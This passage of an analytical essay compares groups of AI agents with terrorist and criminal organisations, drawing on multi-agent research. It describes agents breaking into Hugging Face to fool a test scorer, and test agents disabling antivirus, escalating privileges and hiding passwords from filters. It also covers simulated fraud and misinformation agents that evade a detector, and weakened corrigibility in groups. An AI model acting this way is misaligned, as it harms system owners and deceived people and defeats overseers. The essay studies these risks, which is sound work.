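The six human groups are famous because they did unusual damage. Most groups that set out to hurt people do much less. In *The Nature of the Beast* (2008), the political scientists Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer counted 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005. Only 68 of them, about one in six, killed ten or more people in those eight years, and only 28 killed more than 100.

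Single attacks are just as unequal. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. Above about ten deaths, the numbers roughly follow a power law:

*share of attacks that kill at least x people ∝ x^(−1.4)*

Under this rule, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, because 10 to the power of 1.4 is roughly 25. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. Even so, large attacks are much more common than they would be under a bell curve, which would make an event like 11 September practically impossible. A handful of attacks can therefore account for a large share of all deaths.

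This makes "as dangerous as a terrorist group" an ambiguous standard. A group of agents that caused one accident with ten deaths would have killed more people than most terrorist organisations in Asal and Rethemeyer's list, but it would have to kill thousands to match the worst. People who argue that agents are already comparable can point to the typical group, while those who find the comparison absurd are usually thinking of the worst. The worst groups matter more for policy because they do most of the harm.

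The distribution also makes the agents' short record less reassuring. Clauset and Woodard estimated that a record of that size and length had only an 11–35% chance of containing an attack as deadly as 11 September. If the harm from agents is spread as unevenly, a few dozen known incidents over little more than a year would probably not include anything close to the worst that agents could do. But nobody knows whether the harm is spread that way. Terrorists have always had ways to kill many people at once, and it is unclear whether agents do.

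Early results suggest that the rate of agent misbehavior is uneven. Anthropic found misbehavior in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found it in about one run in twelve, but its test was much harder and had fewer safeguards, and a single agent caused most of the misbehavior. An average across all runs would be of very little use in predicting what might happen in the next bad one.

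### What the records leave out

The human groups in the first table intended the harm they did, apart from some of the people forced to work in the compounds. The agents at Hugging Face and in the Anthropic and AISI tests were trying to pass tests. Their record therefore shows what harm agents may do while pursuing another goal, and it is a poor guide to what a group of agents would do if it wanted to hurt people. It could also overstate the danger from agents in ordinary use, because the companies and AISI had removed safeguards that those agents would have.

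Early discovery also kept some of the totals down. AISI shut down its tests within an hour of noticing a problem, and the malicious package in Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour. We can't tell from either case what would have happened over a month. We also can't tell what human plots would have done if the police hadn't broken them up, but the table of human groups leaves those plots out because I chose groups that succeeded.

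Almost everything known about the agent cases comes from companies that examined their own products or that sell protection against attacks. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and it says the cases in its 2026 report are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. They are a small part of the misuse it deals with, since it banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic also says almost none of the misuse in the report involved its most powerful models. Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, where Anthropic could not have seen it.

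Victims have their own reasons to keep quiet. The European Commission refused to describe its countermeasures, and the firm that investigated the Japanese attacks did not name the companies. The FBI thinks its count of AI-related losses may be too low. Ransomware victims have long hidden payments, so the totals for Conti and Scattered Spider are probably too low also. The harm from espionage is the hardest to measure, because a foreign ministry may never learn which messages a spy read, and nobody can calculate the loss from a negotiation that went badly as a result.

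## Whether agents can organise as well as people do

A criminal group's greatest weakness is often its own members, and its precautions against betrayal usually slow it down. Copies of one AI model avoid much of this problem, but they have faults that human groups do not, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

### What holds criminal groups back

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes terrorist leaders as managers who can't trust their staff. A leader wants violence that serves a political aim, while some members want more violence than is useful and others want to keep the money. To control them, the leader has to ask for reports, receipts and meetings, which leave traces that security services can find. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept expense records like a company's, and American forces captured many of them. A leader who does without this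 paperwork is safer but has less control over what members do.

In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta explains why criminals have trouble finding partners. They have to choose among people willing to break the law, no court will enforce their agreements, and a promising recruit may be an undercover officer. So they look for signals that an impostor would find hard to fake, such as time served in prison. Partners may also tell each other compromising secrets, so each could ruin the other. These methods take time and exclude many capable strangers.

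Secrecy also affects how members communicate. *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit, 2007) compares a drug-importing network with the network behind the attacks of 11 September. Drug traffickers have to act often to make money, so they stayed in close contact around a busy core. The hijackers were preparing a single attack over a long period and could manage with few contacts. A sparse network reveals less when the police catch a member, but news and orders take longer to travel through it.

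It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) criticises criminologists for treating AI almost entirely as a tool, and asks whether theories of human crime will be enough to explain how agents interact. He thinks some may be useful, such as the theory that people learn to break rules from peers who reward them for it, since agents also pick up habits from other agents. But he warns that agents that deal mostly with one another may come to behave less like people.

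### Trust among copies

Shapiro's problem nearly disappears in a group of agents with the same goal. The agents aren't paid, so nobody has to check whether they are stealing wages. The July agents also readily deferred to one another, a kind of obedience that a gang leader might need years to get. Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of this readiness to training in which agents worked as helpers under a coordinating agent.

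This willingness to cooperate comes from training, and different training can make agents uncooperative. Anderson cites Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents, where Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic left that training and some business training out of a later model, and the behaviour disappeared. Anderson also expects agents to shirk and claim credit for others' work if developers reward each one for its own contribution. A group of agents trained this way would have some of the same problems as a gang.

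Copies of a model also fight if their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, each copy soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The copies sabotaged one another's work with self-copying malicious programs, disguised their own programs as another agent's, and locked one another out of the machine.

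Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours per run. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in victory by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although the agents had often locked each other out first. Rival human gangs also make truces, but rarely within hours. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set.

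The July agents also had separate tasks, but one agent's passing score took nothing from another, so they had little to fight over. Thieves who have to divide the proceeds have more reason to fight, and agents competing for scarce compute might too.

Agents that trust one another readily are also easy to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Someone who wanted to mislead a group of weaker agents might only have to post a plausible message where they would read it, whereas an undercover officer may need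 months to win a gang's confidence.

### Shared mistakes

The members of a gang differ in age, experience and nerve, so one of them may object to a bad plan, but copies of a model in the same situation tend to do the same thing. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In a test, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests many times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

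Talking to one another, as the July agents did, helps agents only if at least one of them has a reason to doubt what the rest believe.

Even when one member knows better, the group may not listen. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts among them so that the shared facts favoured the wrong choice and those held by only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17–36%. Human committees have the same weakness, as Anthropic notes, so this is a poor reason to rank agents below people. But a group of a thousand agents may still fail to use much of what its members have found out.

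Adding members can even make a group more uniform. *Scaling Multi-Agent Systems with Prospect-State Propagation* (2026) reports a simulation in which going from 100 to 500 agents raised a realism score only from 81.8% to 82.0%, while a measure of the agents' diversity fell from 43.2% to 33.3%. Diversity fell because the system kept compressing what the agents knew. A design that preserved their differences kept diversity at 56.9% with 500 agents and gained 2.4 percentage points of realism. Sameness therefore depends partly on design, and whoever builds a group can reduce it by giving its members different information.

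### The arithmetic of parallel work

Suppose one agent can do a job in eight hours. If four agents finish it in four hours, they have worked 16 agent-hours between them, so the job takes half the time and costs twice as much. In general:

*relative cost = number of agents ÷ speed-up*

The speed-up is usually smaller than the number of agents because some steps have to wait for others. If *p* is the share of the job that can be divided among *n* agents, a rule named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl gives:

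*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)*

For four agents to finish twice as fast as one, *p* must be two-thirds. The remaining third takes the same time however many agents there are, so even a million agents could not do the job more than three times as fast. The rule also leaves out the time agents spend on messages.

Agents have an advantage over hired workers here because they use hardly any compute while they wait. The job therefore costs twice as much only if the four agents fill their time with messages, repeated work and repairs. An attacker may accept that cost to finish before anyone notices, and one who runs the agents on somebody else's account pays nothing.

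Communication becomes harder as a group grows. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because everyone has more colleagues to talk to. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so four members make 6 pairs and the 1,200 agents that used the July message board make 719,400.

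A shared board replaces all those pairs with one place to read, but the agents still have to do the reading. If each of the 1,200 agents had read all 70,000 messages and files, that would have been 84 million readings in total. Agents have to skip most of what is on such a board, so they are likely to miss discoveries and repeat one another's work.

A board is also nearly the opposite of the hijackers' sparse network, because everyone, including an outsider who finds it, can learn everything at once. To learn as much about a terrorist network, the police might have to turn a member in every cell. The July agents gained speed by giving up nearly all the secrecy that human groups make sacrifices to keep.

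In tests of agents that built web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Larger teams used more tokens, both per agent and in total. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares this pattern to the growth of companies, which can become less efficient once they get too large.

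The other measurement comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study by researchers at Google and MIT. They counted the turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, that teams of different sizes needed for a task, and fitted a curve:

*turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724*

A single agent needed about 7 turns, while a team of ten would need about 157 on this curve. Kim and colleagues conclude that in teams of more than three or four agents, messages use up so much of a fixed budget that each agent has too little left for reasoning.

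That limit depends heavily on the token budget, which averaged only 4,800 per trial. The transcript of a single July agent often ran to many millions of tokens. Agents with that many tokens can exchange a lot of messages, so the result is a warning about waste and does not set a maximum size for a dangerous group.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations of task, model and team design. Teams and single agents got the same tools, instructions and total compute. In one design, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the others, they took orders from a leader, debated as equals, or had a leader and also talked among themselves.

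| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

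Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely, depending mostly on whether a job divides into independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while a second studied a company's filings and a third looked at its operations, and a leader then combined their findings. This raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

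The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Looking up the recipe took no time and all the agents could already see the inventory, so they were using their budget to send each other information they did not need.

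Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Office tasks were a partial exception, since one team design still improved on a single agent's high score. If the pattern holds, better models will make groups unnecessary for many jobs that need them now, and groups will matter most for jobs a single agent can't do. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the July board were of that kind.

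A leader helped mainly by catching mistakes. Teams whose members never checked one another did about four times as badly as teams with a leader on the researchers' measure of extra work caused by coordination failures, but the difference in final results was much smaller. In a separate test on web searches, teams with strong workers and a weak leader did better than teams with weak workers and a strong leader, whereas a human gang may depend heavily on its boss.

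These results are more useful for comparing kinds of task than for judging what agents can do now. The largest teams had nine members, and newer models have since replaced the best ones tested (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The formula Kim and colleagues fitted to their data also explains only about 37% of the variation in results.

Anthropic's experiments used newer models and larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own machine. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and sent them to a separate agent for a final decision. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code.

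With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The group could also search anywhere, and about half of its flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. When Anthropic counted only flaws in code that both had searched, the two methods found a similar number per token, so the experiment does not show that coordination made the agents better at spotting flaws.

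The experiment shows that the group chose well where to look. Its members built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Anderson thinks real attacks already benefit more from coordination than the experiment suggests. A group can take more actions before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one kind of flaw can ask others to look for it in their own parts of the system.

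Work in which every part depends on the others was much harder. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to create a fantasy browser game. The games were all bad. Some groups were only told in general terms to form teams, others had set roles, and others had a chief executive to hand out the work, but how the groups were organised made little difference.

The models differed in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared program and those running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never added, often because they conflicted with one another. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. Agents' ability to work closely together seems to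 be improving quickly, but the test covered only one kind of project, which is weak evidence for a trend.

Agents are therefore already good at the parts of crime that consist of searching, such as looking for weak systems or sorting stolen files. The July attack suited them because it was mostly a search. Agents are much less reliable when a plan has many parts that must fit together, and people still manage such plans better.

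### Simulated fraud and misinformation

In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, the Chinese researchers Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups of agents can also deceive people on a large scale. They built a simulated social network with 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious ones, all of them agents running mainly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They told the malicious agents to spread false news. In a second version, set in an online shop, the malicious agents promoted dishonest sellers with tricks such as fake reviews.

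Some of the malicious groups had a leader that assigned tasks. In the others, each agent could see which posts came from its accomplices and decided for itself whether to support them. The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues say agents in these groups tried a wider variety of approaches, while agents under a leader became more and more alike.

Leaders did succeed in financial analysis, but that is a different kind of task. Somebody has to put the parts of a financial report together, whereas each of a thousand misleading posts can mislead people on its own. The leader here was also no expert, since the experiments mainly used a small model.

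The researchers also varied the number of malicious agents while keeping their total activity constant. A single very active agent reduced the spread of false news, while more than ten agents increased it considerably, though each extra agent added less as the group grew. Organisers of human influence operations also know that many participants are more effective than one very active one.

A second simulation covered a whole fraud, from the first public post to the request for money. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, put 10 fraudsters among 100 ordinary users and used 28 types of scam, including fake investments, jobs and charities. Fraudsters running on the model DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of the users when they could talk privately with one another, compared with 17% when they could not.

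Private talk let the fraudsters share information about a target and approach the same person together. With DeepSeek-R1, at least two fraudsters contacted the same victim in 41% of cases, compared with 6% for a less successful model, DeepSeek-V3. Fraudsters also commented on one another's posts to make them look popular. The most common failures were less typical of a gang. Agents repeated steps, did not notice when they should stop, or drifted away from the task.

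In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) agree with Hammond and colleagues that a group of agents can be dangerous in ways that its members are not. The result for private talk supports this view, but another result from the fraud simulation does not. When the researchers multiplied both the fraudsters and the users by ten, the share of users defrauded was 16.5%, about the same as the 18% in the smaller simulation. The larger group had roughly nine times as many victims because it had ten times as many fraudsters, and its size gave each fraudster no additional advantage.

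### What simulated victims can't tell us

The victims in both simulations were language models, and the results depend heavily on which model played them. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 11% of users when the users ran on one version of Qwen, 4% when they ran on a larger version, and 1% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3 itself. Changing the victims' model affected the outcome far more than private talk did. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, is as easy to defraud as a real person.

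Real people could be harder or easier to cheat than simulated ones. They have their own money to lose, they can ask a relative for advice, and a bank may block the payment. But they can also be lonely, frightened or in debt, and scammers in South-East Asian compounds have taken billions of dollars from such people using scripts and telephones. The simulations are therefore less useful for estimating how much money a group of agents could steal than for learning what makes one group more effective than another.

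Even those comparisons are uncertain. Fraudster agents running on DeepSeek-V3 cheated from 11% to 18% of users in tests that look much the same, so small differences between groups may be due to chance. The 24-point effect of private talk is larger, but the researchers measured it with only one model.

Potential victims can also organise. When all the ordinary users warned one another about scams, the share defrauded fell from 15% to 2%, and it fell nearly as far when only half of them took part. A group of agents might have an advantage over people who don't know one another, but lose much of it once those people start warning one another.

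In both simulations, each malicious agent could also recognise its accomplices' posts with certainty, which human criminals work hard to achieve. None of those accomplices could be an undercover officer, and none could win a lighter sentence by informing on the rest. The closest equivalent to police pressure was a test in the misinformation study, in which a detector kept removing agents it judged to be malicious. The remaining agents noticed and began to write more like ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of them. This caution might also have made their false stories less effective, as it slows human groups down, but the researchers did not measure that effect.

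## Whether a group of agents would have a harmful aim and keep to it

In the simulations of fraud and false news, researchers told the malicious agents to cheat and mislead people. About 700 of the July agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. How much such a group resembles a gang depends on whether the group has an aim or only its members do, where a harmful aim comes from when no person supplies it, and whether the aim lasts beyond one task.

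### Group agents and shared intentions

Philosophers have long asked whether companies, courts and committees can have aims of their own. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as anything that has goals and some picture of how things are, and can act on that picture to pursue those goals. This definition doesn't require feelings or a body, so a company can qualify. List later compared such organisations with AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), since both can pursue goals and affect society without being human.

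A group has trouble meeting this standard when its members disagree. Suppose three robbers will raid a warehouse only if the guard has taken their bribe and the alarm is off. One believes both, another believes only that the guard took the bribe, and the third believes only that the alarm is off. Most of them think the guard took the bribe, and most think the alarm is off, yet two of the three would vote against the raid. List and Pettit conclude that a group can't just adopt the majority view on every point. It needs some procedure for staying consistent, which gives it, in a limited sense, a mind of its own. That procedure may produce a view that most members reject.

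Nearly all of the 1,200 agents on the July message board wanted to fool the scorer, but they had no way to settle what the board as a whole believed, and their coordinators pushed for different things. Smaller teams came closer to acting as a group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that replaced its team's missing file first looked up how a teammate had handled an earlier emergency and followed that precedent.

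Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, set out most fully in *Shared Agency* (2014), requires less. Two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it together, each counts on the other to take part willingly, their plans fit together, and both know all this. Their reasons can differ, as when one wants a nicer house and the other wants the wages. But a gangster who intends that he and his rival go to New York together, and locks the rival in the boot of his car, does not share an intention with him, because he is not counting on the rival to take part willingly.

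Bratman's account fits much of what happened in July, if the agents' written reasoning accurately reflects what they were doing. Agents took separate parts of the attack, reported what they found and often held back when another agent had claimed a job. Some recruiters pressed reluctant agents hard but still needed their agreement.

Which of the two accounts fits a group affects how it can be stopped. A company can keep its aim even when its whole staff changes, because its procedures preserve that aim, whereas a shared intention lasts only as long as enough members hold it. The July attack looked more like a shared intention, since it faded once its main coordinators had stopped running and the other agents had found little of use.

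### Harm without a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as an intention to do harm, as well as a forbidden act. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that an AI agent can't meet this requirement because the law treats it as software or property. It isn't a legal person, and it can't act or have a mind in the legal sense.

Krook's example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in December 2021 told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he tried, and Krook thinks a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The messages encouraged Chail whether or not the chatbot had any intention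 behind them.

Guilt therefore matters for deciding whom to punish, but much less for estimating how much damage a system can do. Campedelli classifies agents' behaviour without settling their nature. *Deviant* behaviour departs from what people expect of a system, *unlawful* behaviour breaks a rule, and *criminal* behaviour falls under criminal law. He counts unauthorised break-ins as criminal, so the attack on Hugging Face would be criminal even though no agent could stand trial for it.

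Krook worries that nobody else could either, because the developer may not have been able to foresee the act and the user may not have asked for it. He proposes making users and developers liable for some harms without proof of intent. People who blame the July attack on negligence would say OpenAI could have foreseen it.

It is still worth checking whether agents have an aim in the everyday sense, because that helps to predict their behaviour. A program that is pursuing something may look for another way round when it is blocked, as the July agents did many times, whereas one that merely has a fault stops once the fault is blocked.

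### Ordinary tasks and forbidden means

The simplest source of a harmful aim is a person who asks for harm, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. The agents then need no motive of their own, and the aim lasts as long as that person holds it. It is harder to explain why agents given ordinary work would attack anyone.

*Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes three tests of this by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Irregular built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave office jobs to agents running on widely available models. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or hacking.

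In one test, a lead agent asked an analyst agent to fetch a fact from a document on the firm's internal website. The analyst reported that only administrators could open the document. The lead agent refused to accept this, and in one run it falsely claimed that the firm's board was furious and told the analyst to use every weakness it could find. The analyst then found a flaw in the website's software, made itself look like an administrator and read the document.

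In another test, an agent that stored backup files received a request to download a file containing malware. The server's antivirus program blocked the download. The agent found an administrator's password in a file on the server and used it to switch off the antivirus program.

In the last test, a writer agent and a reviewer agent drafted social media posts. A user asked for a post that included a password. The reviewer objected, but the writer argued that management had approved the post and that failure would cost the firm money. The reviewer gave in, and the two agents hid the password in the post so that the firm's leak filter would miss it.

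These tests are weaker evidence that agents misbehave on their own than they first appear. Irregular had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. In the backup and social media tests, the harmful aim came from a malicious user, and the agents chose only the forbidden means of achieving it. Irregular says the backup agent was likely to refuse, and it describes one run in which the agent went ahead. It reports misbehaviour in a "meaningful fraction" of runs without giving the fraction.

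But managers do write instructions like these, because such instructions make agents finish more of their work. Irregular also mentions a case outside the laboratory. In February 2026, a programming agent trying to stop a web server ran into a login barrier and gained full control of the machine another way, without asking.

An employee who sees "access denied" usually stops trying. Irregular thinks models often treat it as a problem to solve, as a security researcher might, because they learned from so much writing about security. If so, a harmful aim can begin simply as persistence in an agent skilled enough to get past the obstacle.

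### What the July agents gave as their reasons

The July attack began the same way but on a much larger scale. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and mark every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or the records of earlier attempts | 89 |
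| To gain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Almost all of these agents aimed to pass the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others. Loyalty may have mattered more in other cases, because the investigators found many agents that shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. The investigators did not have time to check the model's marking carefully, so small differences in the table mean little.

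The agents also knew they were doing something their task did not allow. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but they often found agents admitting it. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

One agent came across a Hugging Face account that another agent seemed to be using, concluded that this was "malicious activity" and refused to take part. Another agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines but did neither because of the ethical risk, although it kept using its stolen login.

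A third case shows that a group can also restrain its members. An agent had gained the use of an email account and wanted to write to the owner of a private dataset, politely asking for access. It asked the board for consent, but another agent vetoed the message because it would amount to tricking a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the message had itself found the leaked Hugging Face logins and the first way into the company's servers, so it objected to deceiving one of the company's users even though it was willing to break into the company.

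These scruples rarely changed what agents did, and they never led an agent to warn a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of agents considering it. Those agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority. One agent followed the group's rules in place of the rules it was supposed to follow. It had obtained logins for a cloud service and reasoned that it could try them because nobody on the board had posted a HOLD.

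### Groups that behave worse than their members

An experiment by researchers mainly at Anthropic suggests that this is a general problem. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten of the jobs, the agents acted as business consultants in scenarios drawn from real cases where US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Recommending false stories would bring more views, and leaving sick patients untreated would save money.

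Teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers measured ethics mainly by how well the results matched the behaviour that Anthropic trains its models to show. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale for the consulting jobs. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more jobs, since each refusal got a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

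Shen and colleagues trace the difference to two features of teamwork. An agent that handles one small part of a job tends to overlook the ethical limits on the whole. And when one agent refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing it and passed the work among themselves, and the final proposal didn't mention the refusal. A human gang has more trouble with a member who refuses, because that person knows what the others are planning and might go to the police.

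The researchers do not claim that every model behaves this way. They chose jobs in which profit conflicts with ethics, and they used older models than those in the July attack. Another language model graded the consulting proposals, but people found the same gap when they graded 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. The gap remained when agents reviewed the work.

A mathematical result points in the same direction. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study *corrigibility*, the willingness of an agent to let people correct it or switch it off. They extend an earlier model, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent is unsure whether people will like what it is about to do. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to them and a 40% chance that it costs them 10. It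 can act at once, or wait and let a person who knows the answer stop it if necessary:

*value of acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2*

*value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

Waiting is better because the person will block the action only when it would do harm. So an agent that wants what people want, and knows it could be wrong about what that is, has a reason to accept correction.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that this reason can fail in a group, even if every member would accept correction when alone. In a made-up example, two agents want to use the same scarce resource for the people they serve, and each can either stop for a person or act. If both stop, they get 6 each. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. If both act, they get 1 each. An agent therefore does best by stopping if it expects the other to stop, and by acting if it expects the other to act. If each expects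 the other to act, neither will stop, although both would have stopped if they had been alone.

The proof shows that this can happen under certain conditions, but not how often it does. The July agents weren't competing for one prize, so the made-up case doesn't describe them exactly. But the agent that continued because its peers were "doing it" had decided whether to respect a limit based on what it expected others to do. Developers who test agents one at a time would not see this behavior.

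### Misalignment that spreads between agents

Anderson points out that many well-known accounts of AI catastrophe concern agents with a hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. He argues that context-dependent misalignment can also be dangerous if many agents develop it at once. Copies of a model tend to respond alike, so whatever causes misalignment in one may cause it in thousands. Anderson calls this a "sudden turn", and it would not require any agent to have planned a betrayal or waited for a signal. He considers it less risky than hidden schemers working together, but thinks AI companies and outside evaluators still underestimate it.

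A sudden turn could start when one agent sends a message that persuades another, which passes it on. It could also start with something that many agents read independently, such as a file in a company's shared code. Cutting off the agents' messages to each other would not prevent a turn that started this way.

The evidence that harmful aims can spread between agents through messages is mixed. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found the risk easy to reduce at present, though he suspects that the ideas most likely to spread are hard to produce in an experiment. He also finds the July case hard to interpret, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The board may have given them an excuse for what they were inclined to do, and might have had less effect on agents doing honest work.

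None of this requires a lasting goal, and the July records contain little evidence of one. Agents that secretly wanted to harm people would have had good reason to hide from them. Wijk and colleagues found a lot of reasoning about getting past automated checks, but very little about avoiding people's notice. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions, yet they showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer could also have read. The investigators acknowledge that their searches could have missed subtler deception.

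However, a habit can have some of the same effects as a standing goal. A man who steals whenever he runs out of money is a persistent thief, even if he never plans a theft in advance. OpenAI's agents looked for forbidden ways round an obstacle in May, when one needed a protein file, again in July, and again in the cases involving government databases. Each agent started without the last one's grievances or plans, but similar training led to similar behaviour. This kind of aim doesn't carry over from one task to the next, but it can still have a lasting effect if new agents keep forming it.

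### Whether groups drift towards larger goals

Anderson goes further and argues that groups of agents acting without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members. He gives three mechanisms, building on earlier work by Hu and Mallen.

Anderson calls the first *formation*. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others because it needs more computing power, skill and access than it has. The July agents mostly sought help after getting stuck. As models improve, he expects them to get stuck only on the most ambitious goals, so the groups that form will increasingly have such goals.

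*Drift* happens inside a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, an agent whose new goal requires influence over others will try hardest to spread it. Anderson considers this more speculative and says it is unclear whether more agents would adopt an ambitious goal than a modest one if both were promoted equally.

*Selection* happens when people or accidents destroy some groups and leave others. Anderson expects the survivors to be more secretive and persistent, and therefore more ambitious. Accounts of these groups may also end up in the training text for later models, which could make the behaviour slightly more common each time.

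The July attack supports parts of this argument. Over a few days, the agents' methods escalated from asking for ideas to taking over another company's servers. Two-thirds of the agents in the table wanted infrastructure or logins for general use, and some reasoned that the whole community would benefit from more capabilities. But their ultimate aim was still to pass a test, and the main coordinating agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it looked useless for that. Anderson himself calls the evidence mixed. A few days is also a short time for drift to appear.

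The July agents were stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and the May agent was stuck because it could not reach a file. Better models would get stuck on such tasks too, which weakens the argument about formation. As long as people assign broken tasks, groups can form around very small goals.

The argument about selection seems weaker still. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in early July, it wiped out the old message board, and agents soon started two separate boards on the rebuilt store. No group had survived the rebuild, though Anderson treats the new boards as a sign of persistence. The founder of the larger board did not know about the other. This looks like the same model rediscovering the same idea, perhaps because training had rewarded it earlier. A group that does persist also need not be ambitious, since one that wants very little may survive longest because it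 gives people less reason to look for it.

### Human motives and the idea of a tribe

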